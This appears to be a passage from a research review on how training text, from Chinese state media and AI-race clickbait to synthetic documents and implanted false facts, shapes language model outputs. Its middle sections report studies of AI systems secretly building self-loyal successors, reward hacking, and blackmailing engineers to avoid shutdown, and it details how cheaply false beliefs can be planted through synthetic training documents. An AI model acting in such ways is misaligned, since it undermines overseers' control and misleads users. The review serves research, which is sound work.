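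Waight and colleagues accept that none of the six studies is decisive alone, but argue that state control of the media explains all the results together better than any alternative. They point out that they identified only part of the text that China's government influences, and that nobody can compare a commercial model with an otherwise identical one that never saw such text. In Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs*, they add that they have no evidence that governments have deliberately targeted language models.

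### Newer models

The paper spent almost a year and a half in review, and companies had essentially retired the commercial models it covered by the time it appeared. The researchers repeated the second, fourth and sixth studies on newer models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and the main findings held. They published the results on a companion website. *Model Audit*, the page for the fourth study, reports that every commercial model tested gave more favorable answers about Chinese leaders and institutions in Chinese than in English. Good Authority shows the same relationship between press freedom and favorable answers for GPT-5.5.

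The comparison between old and new models is less reliable. According to *Memorization Evidence*, newer and larger models complete state phrases more often. But the new models were told to continue the text without comment, and their replies could be four times as long. The revised scoring also accepts the right words anywhere in a reply, which gives a long reply more chances to match. Models may well be memorizing more, but some of the increase could come from these changes to the test.

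*Cross-National Audit* also excludes questions that a model refused in either language, whereas the original study scored refusals like any other answer. DeepSeek V4 Pro refused 33.6% of the questions and GPT-5.5 refused 2.5%, so DeepSeek's result covers a much more selective set of questions.

Comparing a model's answers across languages can miss bias that appears in all of them. *Cross-Model Audit* notes that DeepSeek V4 Pro favors China in both Chinese and English, so the gap between its answers is small. By that measure alone, it could look more neutral than a model that repeats official claims only in Chinese. Researchers therefore also need to compare models with one another.

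### The war in Ukraine in 112 languages

*Geopolitical Divisions Across Languages in Large Language Models*, from September 2026, is the widest comparison of languages so far. Chupilkin measured how far GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash agreed with 20 statements about the war in Ukraine in 112 languages. Ten statements expressed pro-Russian views and ten expressed corresponding pro-Ukrainian views. For each language, he subtracted average agreement with the pro-Ukrainian statements from average agreement with the pro-Russian ones, giving a balance between −100 (fully pro-Ukrainian) and 100 (fully pro-Russian).

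The models leaned toward Ukraine in every language. The balance, which is more negative when answers are more pro-Ukrainian, was −70.5 in Ukrainian, −53.9 in Swedish, −45.0 in Russian and −42.7 in Mandarin. Chupilkin matched languages to countries and found that countries whose languages drew more pro-Ukrainian answers tended to give Ukraine more aid relative to the size of their economies (a correlation of −0.71 between balance and aid, across 41 donors). The correlation with votes at the United Nations was weaker, at 0.38 across 183 countries.

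The answers closest to the Russian side were in Sango, a language of the Central African Republic, with a balance of −27.3. There is probably very little text of any kind in Sango, so this result may reflect the model's weakness in the language rather than propaganda, even though Russian security personnel have supported the country's army. A model that can't interpret a statement reliably may give it a middling score, which would pull the balance toward zero and make the answers look more pro-Russian. Many languages with little online text are spoken in African and Asian countries whose governments have given Ukraine less support, so the same effect could produce some of the worldwide pattern. Unlike Waight and colleagues, Chupilkin didn't test for this by asking about an unrelated subject in the same languages.

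This explanation can't account for the results in Russian and Mandarin, which have plenty of text. Mandarin answers differed from the Ukrainian ones about as much as Russian answers did, which fits the earlier finding that models are more favorable to Russia when asked in Chinese. Chupilkin didn't trace any narrative through training data, so he can't say whether Chinese state media are responsible.

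### Would it work for English clickbait?

Waight and colleagues expect an institution to influence models most when it produces a critical mass of one kind of text, phrases its main ideas consistently, and writes in a language that is scarce in training data and largely confined to one country. An institution need not meet all three conditions to have some influence. A smaller study in the paper, on how models describe countries' vaccine schedules, suggests that the third condition also matters for public health information. Chinese state media clearly meet the first two conditions and come closer to the third than English writing does. English clickbait about the AI race meets the conditions much less well.

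**Volume.** Nobody has counted AI-race clickbait in a training dataset. The closest documented example, the Shadow Play network, published about 4,500 videos, compared with 3.1 million matching documents in CulturaX. Pravda, a content farm, has published millions of articles, but mostly about other subjects. The third study used only 6,400 articles, which any content farm could produce, but the model saw them in one block at the end of training, in a language it barely knew, so the study doesn't show that 6,400 are enough. Clickbait could therefore meet the first condition, but there is no good evidence that it does.

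Chinese newspapers that receive a script must print it, which is how 30 of them come to publish identical sentences on the same day. Content farms have no such instructions. They copy one another but also vary their stories, following whichever claim attracts viewers. One channel might claim that China has already won while another claims that America is pulling ahead. The stories share the language of races, leads and winners, so clickbait could reinforce the race frame without teaching a model any particular claim about who is ahead.

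**A language with little other text.** English meets neither part of this condition, since it dominates most training data and many countries write in it. Even if there were as many English clickbait pages as the 3.1 million documents in CulturaX, they would make up only about one in 3,000 of the 9.7 billion English pages that Olmo 3's developers had left after removing duplicates. In the Chinese part of CulturaX, the same number of documents is one in 61. The comparison is rough because the two datasets differ in age and cleaning. Clickbait's share of pages about AI would be higher, but there it would compete with reporting and with criticism that its publishers, unlike China's government, can't censor.

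English AI-race clickbait therefore probably has a much weaker effect on broad questions, such as whether China leads in AI, than Chinese state media have on questions about the Communist Party. As with Pravda's articles, the likely exceptions are narrow claims that reputable outlets ignore and languages with little text on the web.

The failure of the third condition also makes slant harder to measure. Waight and colleagues could detect a slant in Chinese answers because they had English answers to compare them with. If English writing about AI is itself slanted, comparing the two would show a difference but not which language's text caused it. The English slant might carry over into other languages, since the researchers cite evidence that models use English as an internal intermediate step.

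Official Chinese writing fits the conditions better than any other writing about AI. According to the official account of a 2025 Politburo session, translated by CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, Xi explained what China must do to "win superiority" in AI. Newspapers repeat such language in fixed phrases, and it has less other writing to compete with in Chinese than it would in English. None of the six studies asked models about AI, but the fourth could easily be adapted to do so. Researchers could ask models in both languages whether AI development is a race and who is winning, then repeat the third study with official articles about AI to see whether the answers change.

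## Experiments that add stories about AI, clickbait or invented facts to training

Adding Chinese state media to a model's training made its answers about China's government more favorable. Researchers have run similar experiments with documents about how AI systems behave, with viral social media posts and with invented facts. None of them used clickbait about the AI race, but each used text that shares a trait with it, because such clickbait is about AI, often sensational and sometimes false.

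### Documents about how AI behaves

An AI system is misaligned if it pursues aims that its developers don't want. Descriptions of such systems are common online, in science fiction, research papers and warnings about the future. According to the self-fulfilling misalignment hypothesis, a model trained on these descriptions learns to predict that AI systems will misbehave, and then misbehaves itself when a prompt identifies it as an AI.

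Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested the hypothesis in *Alignment Pretraining* by comparing models trained on different text about AI. Each model had 6.9 billion parameters (the internal settings that training adjusts), which is small by current standards. They trained each model on 500 billion tokens of web text, then on 50 billion tokens of mostly higher-quality text in midtraining, a late stage of pretraining. One full run took about 20,000 hours of chip time, which helps explain why such experiments are rare.

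The first model learned from ordinary web text. For the second, the researchers used a blocklist to remove documents about AI or about hostile nonhuman minds such as HAL 9000, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. For the other two, they kept the ordinary text and added about 1% synthetic documents, which were written by language models. One model got documents in which AI systems misbehaved, and the other got documents in which AI systems considered misbehaving and decided against it. The synthetic documents imitated news articles, research papers, textbook chapters, science fiction and other forms.

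The researchers then gave the models 4,174 scenarios with two possible actions, one of them misaligned. In one scenario, an AI designs its successor and can make the successor loyal either to the developers' specification or, secretly, to the AI itself. The synthetic documents covered 2,671 scenarios, with roughly 2,800 documents of each kind per scenario. The other 1,503 were held out, so no synthetic document was based on them. The table gives the percentage of misaligned choices, including those of extra models that saw the synthetic documents only late in training. The researchers gave the post-trained models the instruction "You are an AI assistant."

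| Text about AI in training | Base model, covered scenarios | Base model, held-out scenarios | After post-training, covered scenarios | After post-training, held-out scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 44.7 | 39.6 | 41.0 | 38.8 |
| AI text filtered out | 30.9 | 21.7 | 31.4 | 25.7 |
| Misbehaving AI, added throughout | 50.8 | 40.1 | 26.8 | 19.1 |
| Misbehaving AI, midtraining only | 67.2 | 59.8 | 46.8 | 41.3 |
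| Misbehaving AI, at the very end | 73.5 | 67.9 | 47.5 | 42.6 |
| Well-behaved AI, added throughout | 9.2 | 5.9 | 12.4 | 9.6 |
| Well-behaved AI, at the very end | 0.9 | 0.6 | 14.4 | 13.5 |

The documents about well-behaved AI made the biggest difference, cutting misaligned choices from 45% to 9%. Some of that improvement may come from better understanding of the question. A model choosing at random would pick the misaligned action half the time, so the 45% rate for the model trained on ordinary web text may partly reflect a small model's difficulty with the question. That model was also the most likely to favor an option because of its position in the list. The added documents could have taught the model which answer people expect from an AI, as well as making it more likely to behave well.

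Ordinary web text about AI probably pushes models toward misaligned choices. The model trained on filtered data chose the misaligned action only 31% of the time. If it had just been confused about AI, it should have guessed more, which would move the rate toward 50%. The experiment doesn't show which text is responsible, because the filter removed journalism and research as well as stories about killer robots. The filter flagged 9.3% of the pretraining data, so it presumably also caught many pages that had little to do with AI.

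### Why misbehaving AI had so little effect

Adding documents about misbehaving AI throughout training raised the rate of misaligned choices from 45% to 51% in scenarios the documents covered, but left it at 40% in held-out scenarios. The model seems to have learned what AI systems do in particular situations, but not that they generally misbehave.

Post-training then reversed the effect. The model whose training included text about misbehaving AI made misaligned choices 27% of the time, compared with 41% for the model trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that a model trained on many examples of bad behavior may learn to recognize it more clearly, which makes the behavior easier to train away. This explanation fits some earlier research on toxic text, but they didn't test it.

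Such documents can do harm when they are added late in training. When the researchers saved them for midtraining or for a final billion tokens of training, the rate rose to between 67% and 74%. It rose almost as much in the held-out scenarios. These models were trained on about 500 million tokens of synthetic text, less than a tenth of the amount the other model received throughout its training. Post-training didn't reverse the effect of the late documents, though it reduced the gap with the ordinary model from as much as 29 percentage points to about 6.

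People who publish clickbait can't choose when a developer trains on it. Their pages would normally be scattered through the web crawl, as the documents were in the 51% model, and developers tend to save the final stages of training for text they consider good. Clickbait would also have to make up about 1% of all training text to match the share used in the experiment, which is thousands of times more than Shadow Play's entire output.

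The 51% figure is also uncertain. Tice and colleagues trained one model for each condition, so they don't know how much the results would vary if they repeated the training with the same text. The model's rate of misaligned choices fell substantially early in midtraining, even though it was still being trained on text about misbehaving AI, and the researchers couldn't explain why. Chance variation between training runs could plausibly account for a rise of six points, but it is much less likely to account for a fall of 36.

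The type of writing also mattered. In a separate test, the researchers added public-domain novels, including *Huckleberry Finn*, rewritten to include a kind AI companion. The collection had 880 million tokens, more than the late batches of synthetic documents, but it did far less to reduce misaligned choices. One likely reason is that most of a novel is about the plot and other characters. Clickbait is more like the synthetic documents, because it states its claim in the headline and then repeats it. But AI-race clickbait is mostly about what companies and governments do, so a model could train on a lot of it without learning much about how an AI assistant should act.

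### Does post-training matter more?

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which an AI secretly designs its successor to serve its own aims. Some readers objected that publishing stories like this could make them come true. The group's *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy*, which predates Tice and colleagues' experiment, argues that pretraining has only a minor influence on how a model behaves, and that post-training matters more and uses a growing share of computing power. The group points out that Anthropic's model, Claude, mostly behaves like the helpful assistant it was trained to be and very little like the Terminator, despite all the fiction about evil robots.

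The group also cites an experiment at Anthropic. Researchers trained Claude on fake documents that described it as a habitual "reward hacker", a system that games the scoring of a task instead of doing the task. Claude then gamed a task more often than it did after training on documents that described it as honest. Even simple post-training removed most of the difference if it addressed behavior and not just the format of answers. The group also argues that one more scenario is "a drop in the ocean" of text about AI. If the problem turned out to be real, AI companies could filter their training data, which in its view would be easier than asking the whole world to stop writing about misalignment.

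The AI Futures Project has a stake in this conclusion, since its best-known work is the kind of story that worried its critics. Still, its argument is plausible, and the results from Tice and colleagues support part of it. Post-training eliminated the small effect of adding documents about misbehaving AI throughout training and greatly reduced the effect of adding them late. Tice and colleagues also tested Olmo 3 7B, a public model of similar size that hadn't been trained on their documents. Under the same instruction, it made misaligned choices 13.6% of the time, compared with 12.4% for the model trained on documents about well-behaved AI, so different training can apparently produce similar results.

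But the models still differed after identical post-training: the one trained on text about well-behaved AI made misaligned choices 12% of the time, and the ordinary model 41%. Filtering also had a lasting effect. These results are hard to reconcile with the view that pretraining matters little. They may, however, overstate how long its effects last in commercial models, because the researchers' safety training mostly covered harmful requests from users, not power-seeking by the AI. The researchers also didn't use reinforcement learning, in which a model practices tasks and is rewarded for success.

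Claude is a less convincing example than the AI Futures Project suggests. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) write in *Teaching Claude Why* that models from several companies, including Anthropic's Claude 4 family, sometimes took seriously misaligned actions in fictional tests, such as blackmailing engineers to avoid being shut down. According to Ars Technica's *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act "evil"* (2026), Anthropic now thinks the main cause was web text portraying AI as evil and keen to preserve itself. The company knows its training data better than outsiders do, so its view deserves some weight. But evidence that better documents improve Claude's behavior wouldn't show that bad ones caused the blackmail.

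Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, tested documents against post-training more directly. They trained GLM-4.5-Air, an open model with about 110 billion parameters, on 190 million tokens of documents about an invented world in which AI clerks assign crews to trading voyages. The documents said that clerks follow a charter based on fairness. The researchers then trained the model on 8,192 worked examples in which the charter's choice was also the most profitable one, so the examples fit either motive. When the charter and profit later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time.

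The researchers then changed 164 of the examples, or 2%, to favor profit over the charter and repeated the training. The model now followed the charter only 13% of the time. A similar change in the opposite direction reduced profit-seeking from 92% to 46% in a model that had read about profit-seeking clerks. A few clear examples in post-training can override a very large number of documents. The invented world kept out most of what the model already knew, which makes the comparison clean but also unlike one about a subject such as China, which a model has already read a lot about.

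Other studies disagree on how long such effects last. *Model Spec Midtraining* found that two models with identical fine-tuning could end up with different values because they had earlier been trained on different explanations of the behavior being taught. Baines and colleagues report that the improvements Kutasov and colleagues got by training on documents can survive reinforcement learning, but also that OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* found the effects of such documents tended to disappear when models were trained to reason.

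Together, the experiments suggest that post-training usually overrides the influence of earlier text on behaviors it directly addresses, and that earlier text has more influence on matters post-training leaves open. Developers have strong reasons to train models not to blackmail people, but much less reason to train them on whether a particular Chinese laboratory has made a particular chip. The AI Futures Project's objection is therefore more convincing about how a model behaves than about what it says on narrow strategic questions.

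The "drop in the ocean" argument also applies better to a single scenario than to a content farm, which can publish thousands of versions of the same claim. Tice and colleagues' results give some support to filtering, the group's preferred remedy, but adding documents about well-behaved AI worked better than removing text about AI.

### Training on junk posts

"Brain rot" is a popular name for the mental effects of too much trivial online content. In *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"*, Xing, Hong and colleagues (2025) tested whether something similar happens to language models. They used posts from Twitter (now X) and defined junk in two ways.

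Under the first definition, a post was junk if it had fewer than 30 tokens and more than 500 likes, reposts, replies and quotes in total. The comparison posts had over 100 tokens and no engagement. The definition didn't depend on content, so a viral post of President Trump's slogan "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" would count as junk, but a long conspiracy theory with no engagement would not.

The second definition is closer to clickbait. GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model, labeled posts as junk if they had superficial subjects, such as conspiracy theories and exaggerated claims, or an attention-seeking style. Its labels agreed with those of three graduate students 76% of the time, so a fair number of posts were probably in the wrong group.

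Xing and colleagues continued the pretraining of four small models on junk posts, comparison posts or a mixture, then gave them a short round of post-training. The full dose was about 1.2 million tokens, tiny compared with the trillions used in pretraining, but it came at the end, when the models were trained on nothing else. The table shows Llama 3 8B's scores on difficult school science questions, answered with step-by-step reasoning, and on finding information in long texts. Before the continued pretraining, the model scored 77.2 on the science questions and 93.9 on the long texts.

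| Share of junk | Science, popular posts | Science, sensational posts | Long texts, popular posts | Long texts, sensational posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 72.1 | 76.6 | 89.7 | 93.8 |
| 20% | 71.2 | 77.6 | 89.7 | 93.4 |
| 50% | 69.3 | 77.3 | 80.0 | 93.0 |
| 80% | 64.1 | 77.6 | 79.0 | 92.9 |
| 100% | 57.2 | 67.7 | 71.0 | 86.2 |

Short, popular posts lowered the scores more as their share of the training data increased. Sensational posts had almost no effect until they made up all of the training data, when the science score fell by about nine points. No developer would train a model only on clickbait, so the result for sensational posts, the more relevant definition, is fairly reassuring.

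The science scores fell mainly because models skipped steps in their reasoning or answered without reasoning at all. This isn't very surprising, since they were trained on posts with fewer than 30 tokens, but the posts' popularity also mattered. When the researchers selected posts by popularity alone, models trained on junk posts scored 16.6 points lower on the science test than models trained on comparison posts. The gap was 10.0 points when they selected by length alone. They don't know why popular posts have this effect.

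Models trained on junk were also more willing to follow harmful instructions, and training on short, popular posts raised their scores on a test of psychopathic traits. These results were less consistent. On one test, Llama's rate of harmful compliance rose from 61.4% to 84.4% after training on clickbait, but it also rose to 83.8% after training on the non-clickbait comparison posts. Most of the increase therefore came from the extra training rather than the clickbait.

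The damage from short, popular posts was hard to undo. After post-training with almost five times as many tokens as the junk data, Llama's science score was still 17.3 points below its original level. Llama recovered much of its ability when a stronger model repeatedly criticized its answers, although the stronger model may have supplied some of the missing reasoning.

Xing and colleagues measured abilities, safety and personality, but their tests weren't designed to show whether a model had accepted the posts' claims. Worse reasoning could still affect what a model says about AI competition. For example, a model that skips steps might repeat the first confidently stated figure it finds about Chinese chips without checking what the figure measures. Such errors could favor either country, so they wouldn't necessarily make models say that China is winning or that AI development is a race.

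### Invented facts

Experiments that implant false facts bear most directly on what models say. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tried to implant invented facts in Llama 3.3 70B, one at a time. For each fact, a language model wrote 40,000 documents, such as news articles, academic papers and textbook passages, that presented it as true and added supporting details. The researchers mixed these with 40,000 ordinary web pages and trained the finished model on the mixture. Writing the documents cost about $80 per fact with one model and $16 with a cheaper one, which a content farm could easily afford.

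They tested 24 invented facts of four kinds:

| Kind of claim | Example | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Event after the model's training data ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS | Took hold most fully |
| Earlier event that could have happened | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to the LIV tour in 2022 | Took hold and survived most challenges |
| Technical claim that sounds right | Roman concrete heals itself by absorbing methane | Mostly took hold, but left internal signs of being false |
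| Obvious falsehood | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Often gave way under scrutiny |

Slocum and colleagues used three groups of tests to find out whether a model would do more than repeat the claim. Some checked whether it applied the claim without being asked about it. For example, a model trained on the claim that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F had to write code for a smart oven and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. Other tests challenged the claim. The researchers told the model that its recent training had contained something false, asked it to find errors in a text that repeated the claim, or had another model argue against it for four turns. The model usually kept asserting plausible claims, and it sometimes tried to persuade the opposing model.

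In the third group of tests, the researchers trained probes, simple programs that try to tell true statements from false ones using a model's internal activity. Ordinary probes classified most of the implanted claims as true. A stricter kind, which the researchers trained on a smaller model, classified many of them as false, but it missed all the claims about events after the training data ended and three of the five about plausible earlier events. A probe can react to something other than truth, such as the odd style of synthetic documents, so its result is weaker evidence of disbelief than an argument that changes the model's answer.

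False claims took hold more easily when they were plausible. On most tests, the likelihood that the original model gave to the false answer explained roughly 60% of the variation in how well claims took hold. The results for recent events may make implanting look easier than it was, because the researchers chose surprising real events, such as the fall of Syria's Assad government, and often implanted the claim that they hadn't happened. The original model already rated many of those claims as plausible. For obvious falsehoods, results also depended on the test. The model trained on a false law of gravity used that law to solve physics problems but identified it as false when asked to criticize a text about it.

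Larger models accepted the claims at least as readily as smaller ones. Neither making a model reason for longer nor changing how credible the documents' sources looked had much effect. The claims also carried over from English documents into answers in Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Korean.

### How much false text does it take?

In Slocum and colleagues' experiments, models usually began to accept a claim after training on 2,000 to 10,000 documents, or 1 million to 5 million tokens. Paraphrases of a single description were enough to change direct answers, but more varied documents made the model better at applying the claim elsewhere. Forty sites that reword the same story could therefore add to its influence on direct answers, but these results suggest that forty would be far too few to make a model accept it.

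Shadow Play's 4,500 videos would fall within that range if someone transcribed all of them, but they covered many different claims. The experiment also gave its false documents advantages that web pages don't have. The documents came at the end of training, agreed with one another and stated the claim directly, and the ordinary pages mixed in with them weren't chosen to contradict it. The threshold in ordinary pretraining could be much higher.

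In *Layer of Truth*, Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2025) continued the pretraining of four small Qwen models on competing true and false statements about 52 subjects, written in the style of social media, encyclopedias, news, forums and academic papers. In the false statements, for example, the capital of France was Marseille and the atomic number of gold was 78. The share of false statements varied between experiments.

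When 10% of the statements were false, the models gave the false answer 5% to 9% of the time. The rate was 27% to 33% when half were false, and over 55% when at least 90% were. The share of unclear answers stayed about the same, so the models mostly switched from the right answer to the wrong one instead of becoming less sure. The switch often came suddenly, after a long period of training with little change. When every statement was false, the shift was visible after about 100,000 tokens.

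False claims would probably have only a small effect on what models say about well-covered facts at shares like the 1.5% or 15% in the rough estimate for Shadow Play's scripts, because most of the relevant text would contradict them. The effect may be larger for a claim that reputable outlets ignore. If nearly every page about a Chinese one-nanometer chip says that it exists, the share of false text on that subject is close to 100%, even though there are very few pages.

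The comparison is rough because Churina and colleagues used facts that models had already seen many times, and they trained small models on almost nothing but these 52 subjects. Common facts shifted more than specialized ones, contrary to what one might expect. A model would have less existing knowledge to contradict a new claim about AI, but trillions of tokens about everything else would dilute the claim's influence.

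AI-race clickbait may influence models more than its volume suggests because it is plausible. Much of it concerns recent events, such as a new chip or a secret government project, and models most readily accepted invented events set after their training data ended. A false report of a Chinese breakthrough would also be plausible given earlier training data showing that China is catching up. Developers who update a model with a recent crawl therefore have more reason to worry about false AI news than about a page saying that gravity follows an inverse cube law. If reputable outlets cover the same event, though, the crawl will also include their articles.

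Slocum and colleagues found that models gave up facts from a prompt more readily than facts they had learned from documents. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) found the same even for a model trained to believe whatever facts its prompt contained. When repeatedly challenged, that model held those facts less firmly than models trained on 10,000 documents about a single fact. It may be similarly easy to argue a chatbot out of a false claim from a web search, since the page becomes part of the text it is answering from, but this only helps users who already have reason to doubt the answer.

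### Acting, reasoning and describing the world

Training can change how a model acts, how well it reasons or what it says about the world, but these don't always change together. After training on the 2% of examples that favored profit, the model in Baines and colleagues' experiment stopped following the charter in most cases, but it still described the charter accurately and said it preferred rules over profit. In another version, models trained with reinforcement learning sometimes quoted the charter in their reasoning but then chose the cheaper crew. Churina and colleagues found that training on false facts left models' scores on alignment tests largely unchanged but made some of their commonsense reasoning worse.

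Only tests of what a model says about the world show directly how training affects its strategic claims. Tice and colleagues' scenarios test what an AI would do, so a model that chooses to deceive its developers could still give a sensible estimate of the risk from AI, and a well-behaved one could claim that China has already won the AI race. Xing and colleagues test whether a model can work out an answer, which doesn't show what it would say about a rival state.

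The implanted facts are about the world, but most are claims that someone could check. Slocum and colleagues note that they studied isolated facts, not connected systems of belief or value judgements. Their method is well suited to a false claim about a chip, but nobody appears to have tried to use such documents to implant the race frame.

Tice and colleagues have released their models, so other researchers could use them to study part of this problem without training new ones. The filtered model was trained on very little text about AI, so it would suit the test that Kauk suggested for the 10% risk estimate. Researchers could also compare how often it and the model trained on ordinary web text describe AI development as a race. Both models may be too small to give consistent answers. The filter also removed polls, journalism and clickbait together, so a difference between the models would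 show only that some kind of web text about AI affects what models say about it.

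## Do models discount unreliable sources?

If forty sites copied the invented article headlined "China has already won the AI race", a careful reader would ask whether the sites had checked the story separately and how often such sites are right. A model that accounted for neither factor could become very confident because of one unreliable report.

### Ten reports or one?

Suppose a claim has a 10% chance of being true before anyone reports it, so the odds are 1 to 9. Suppose also that a report is 1.5 times as likely to appear if the claim is true as if it is false. Each independent report then multiplies the odds by 1.5:

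odds after *n* independent reports = (1/9) × 1.5ⁿ

probability = odds / (1 + odds)

Ten independent reports multiply the odds by 1.5¹⁰, or about 57.7, which raises them to 6.4 to 1, a probability of about 86%. But if one site wrote the story and nine others copied it without checking, the copies would exist whether or not the claim was true, so they add no evidence. The odds then rise only to 1.5/9, or 1 to 6, and the probability to about 14%. Someone who mistook forty copies for independent reports would put the odds at more than a million to one.

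The multiplier depends on the source. For a site that would print the story whether or not it was true, the multiplier is 1, and even a thousand such reports should leave the probability unchanged. A single report from a careful outlet might have a multiplier of 10, which would raise the probability from 10% to 53%.

This calculation describes how an ideal reasoner would weigh the evidence, not how models are trained. A model can learn to predict a copied article very well without any view on whether the article is true. Removing duplicates from the training data keeps some copies from counting as extra evidence, but it misses paraphrases, which were enough to change models' direct answers in Slocum and colleagues' experiments. Models therefore probably don't treat reworded copies as one report.

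### Learning which source to trust

Training could still teach a model to give some sources more weight than others. Learning an outlet's statements helps the model predict other pages if those pages usually agree with the outlet, but not if they usually contradict it.

*Taken out of context* (Berglund, Stickland and colleagues, 2023) tested this with two invented outlets, TechNews and BusinessNews. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, on the outlets' conflicting descriptions of what 60 made-up chatbots did. For 40 of the chatbots, the training text also included descriptions with no source, and the researchers controlled how often these agreed with TechNews. They then asked the model about the other 20 chatbots.

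The model gave the TechNews version 98% of the time when the unsourced text always agreed with TechNews, 100% when TechNews was right in 90% of cases, 92% when it was right in 75%, and 60% when the outlets were equally reliable. Choosing TechNews nearly every time is sensible even if it is right in only 75% of cases, since it is still the better guess. But a well-calibrated model would be only 75% confident in that guess, and the experiment didn't measure confidence. The model also had only to repeat a description. When the researchers tried making it act on the more reliable outlet's description, the early results were inconclusive.

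In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2024; first released in 2023) tested whether a source's record changes how much a model learns from it later. They gave famous people random aliases and trained a model on definitions stating which alias belonged to whom. Each definition began with one of two tags, both random strings. Definitions with the first tag were always right, and those with the second were always wrong. The model could learn which tag was reliable because the training data also contained questions and answers about the aliases. For example, a definition identifying "xyz" as Cleopatra matched an answer describing xyz as a queen.

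In a second stage, the researchers trained the model on new definitions, some with each tag, this time without questions and answers. Although all the new definitions were correct, the model later answered questions about the new aliases better if their definitions had carried the reliable tag. It had learned to learn more from the reliable source than from the other, which the researchers call implicit meta-learning. The effect was small but statistically significant.

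Other results are less reassuring. When each tag was a correct guide 95% of the time, the model relied on the tag more than on the evidence about the individual definition. A model could therefore absorb the occasional errors of an outlet with a good record. On one test, the model learned more from text with a tag it had never seen than from text with the reliable tag, and the researchers couldn't explain why. If the same thing happened with websites, a model might not discount a new content farm the way it would an old one.

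It is hard to tell how strong implicit meta-learning would be in ordinary pretraining. Larger models showed more of it, but larger training batches weakened it, and developers train large models in large batches. The experiments also used only toy data.

In both experiments, a source counted as reliable if it agreed with other training text. Agreement is usually a decent sign of accuracy, but it fails when most pages on a subject repeat the same false story, because the copies make one another look reliable. Krasheninnikov and colleagues warn that widespread conspiracy theories could mislead models in this way. Slocum and colleagues' results for Llama 3.3 70B, a larger and more recent model, are also evidence against discounting, because the apparent credibility of the documents' sources made little difference.

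### Labeling documents with their web address

Developers usually remove a page's address before training, which makes it harder for a model to learn about sources because it must infer where a text came from by its style. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) placed the site's name, such as en.wikipedia.org, in front of each document for the first 90% of training. They left the names out for the last 10% so that the model would also work without them.

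Their main model had 1.6 billion parameters and trained on 160 billion tokens. The table shows average scores on ten standard tests, mostly of general knowledge and common sense.

| Label on each document | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 55.7 |
| None, but 50% more training data | 56.7 |
| Site name | 56.7 |
| Random code for each site | 56.7 |
| Ending of the address only, such as "org" | 56.2 |
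| Short topic written by another model | 56.6 |

Training with site names gave the same average score as training on 50% more data without them. Random codes worked as well as real names, so the model didn't need to recognize "wikipedia" as a word. It could still have learned that pages with a particular code were accurate, much as the model in the alias experiment learned about random tags. But topic labels, which don't identify the source, worked almost as well. The benefit may come mainly from grouping similar documents, whether or not the model learns which groups to trust.

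One of the ten tests, TruthfulQA, checks whether a model repeats common misconceptions. Labels raised the score from 35.2 to 38.5, but extra data without labels raised it to 37.8, so most of the gain may not be specific to labels. The researchers also trained each model only once, so a three-point difference could partly be chance.

Labels had a clearer effect in prompts. The labeled model scored 60.9 on a test of common sense when the address of the trivia site factmonster.com preceded each question. It scored 53.6 with the address of 4chan, an anonymous forum known for offensive posts, and 54.7 with no address. The model had evidently learned that different addresses go with different kinds of text. Someone who wants accurate answers could use that, but it doesn't show that the model had discounted 4chan's claims during training.

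Later results differ on which labels help. Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025), in *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, trained models of similar size on a different dataset. A model trained with full web addresses needed 60 billion tokens to match the results of standard training on 100 billion, but quality scores and broad topic labels didn't speed up training. The addresses helped only when the prompt included several worked examples. They also failed to reproduce the benefit of Gao and colleagues' method, possibly because their data and tests were different.

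In a follow-up, *Beyond URLs*, Fan, Hashemi and colleagues (2025) found that quality scores do help if they are detailed enough. Scores rounded to whole numbers made no noticeable difference, but scores at least ten times finer worked about as well as web addresses. Using both together gave no lasting extra benefit. These scores estimate how educational a page is and, like Olmo's quality scores, don't measure whether it is true.

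A result about how many facts a model can store inspired much of this research. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained models on a mixture that was seven-eighths junk and one-eighth useful facts. The junk greatly reduced how many useful facts the models learned, unless training went on much longer. Adding a special marker to the useful text reversed part of this loss. A model trained on the mixture with the marker stored about as much after seeing each useful fact 300 times as a model trained without junk stored after 100.

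This suggests that a model can learn to give more weight to a labeled source. The experiment also shows that junk can reduce how many useful facts a model learns. But the junk was unrelated to those facts and didn't contradict them, so the experiment doesn't show what a model learns when a reliable page and a false one cover the same subject.

Developers have started to use labels when training models they release. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), the technical report on an open model, describes labeling each document with its type, language, domain and source during pretraining, with the stated aim of using data more efficiently and speeding up learning. So far, there is fairly good evidence that labels make training more efficient, but little that they make answers more truthful. A direct test would put false claims only on pages from unreliable sites, train one model with labels and one without,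 and compare how often each repeats the claims.

### Measuring source discernment

Unreliable sources can also appear in a model's prompt, for example when it searches the web. Swapping the country that endorses a policy changes models' answers, but this doesn't show whether models also respond to how reliable a source is.

Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues (2026), in *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*, built a test called Learn2Discern to measure whether models discount unreliable sources. They ask a model a question with a numeric answer, tell it that a particular news site gave a certain answer, then ask again and record how far the model's answer moves. They make up the site's answer by multiplying the true one by 1/3, 1/2, 1, 2 or 3. They chose 132 real news sites that vary in popularity and reliability, and measured reliability with a score that combines several independent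 ratings.

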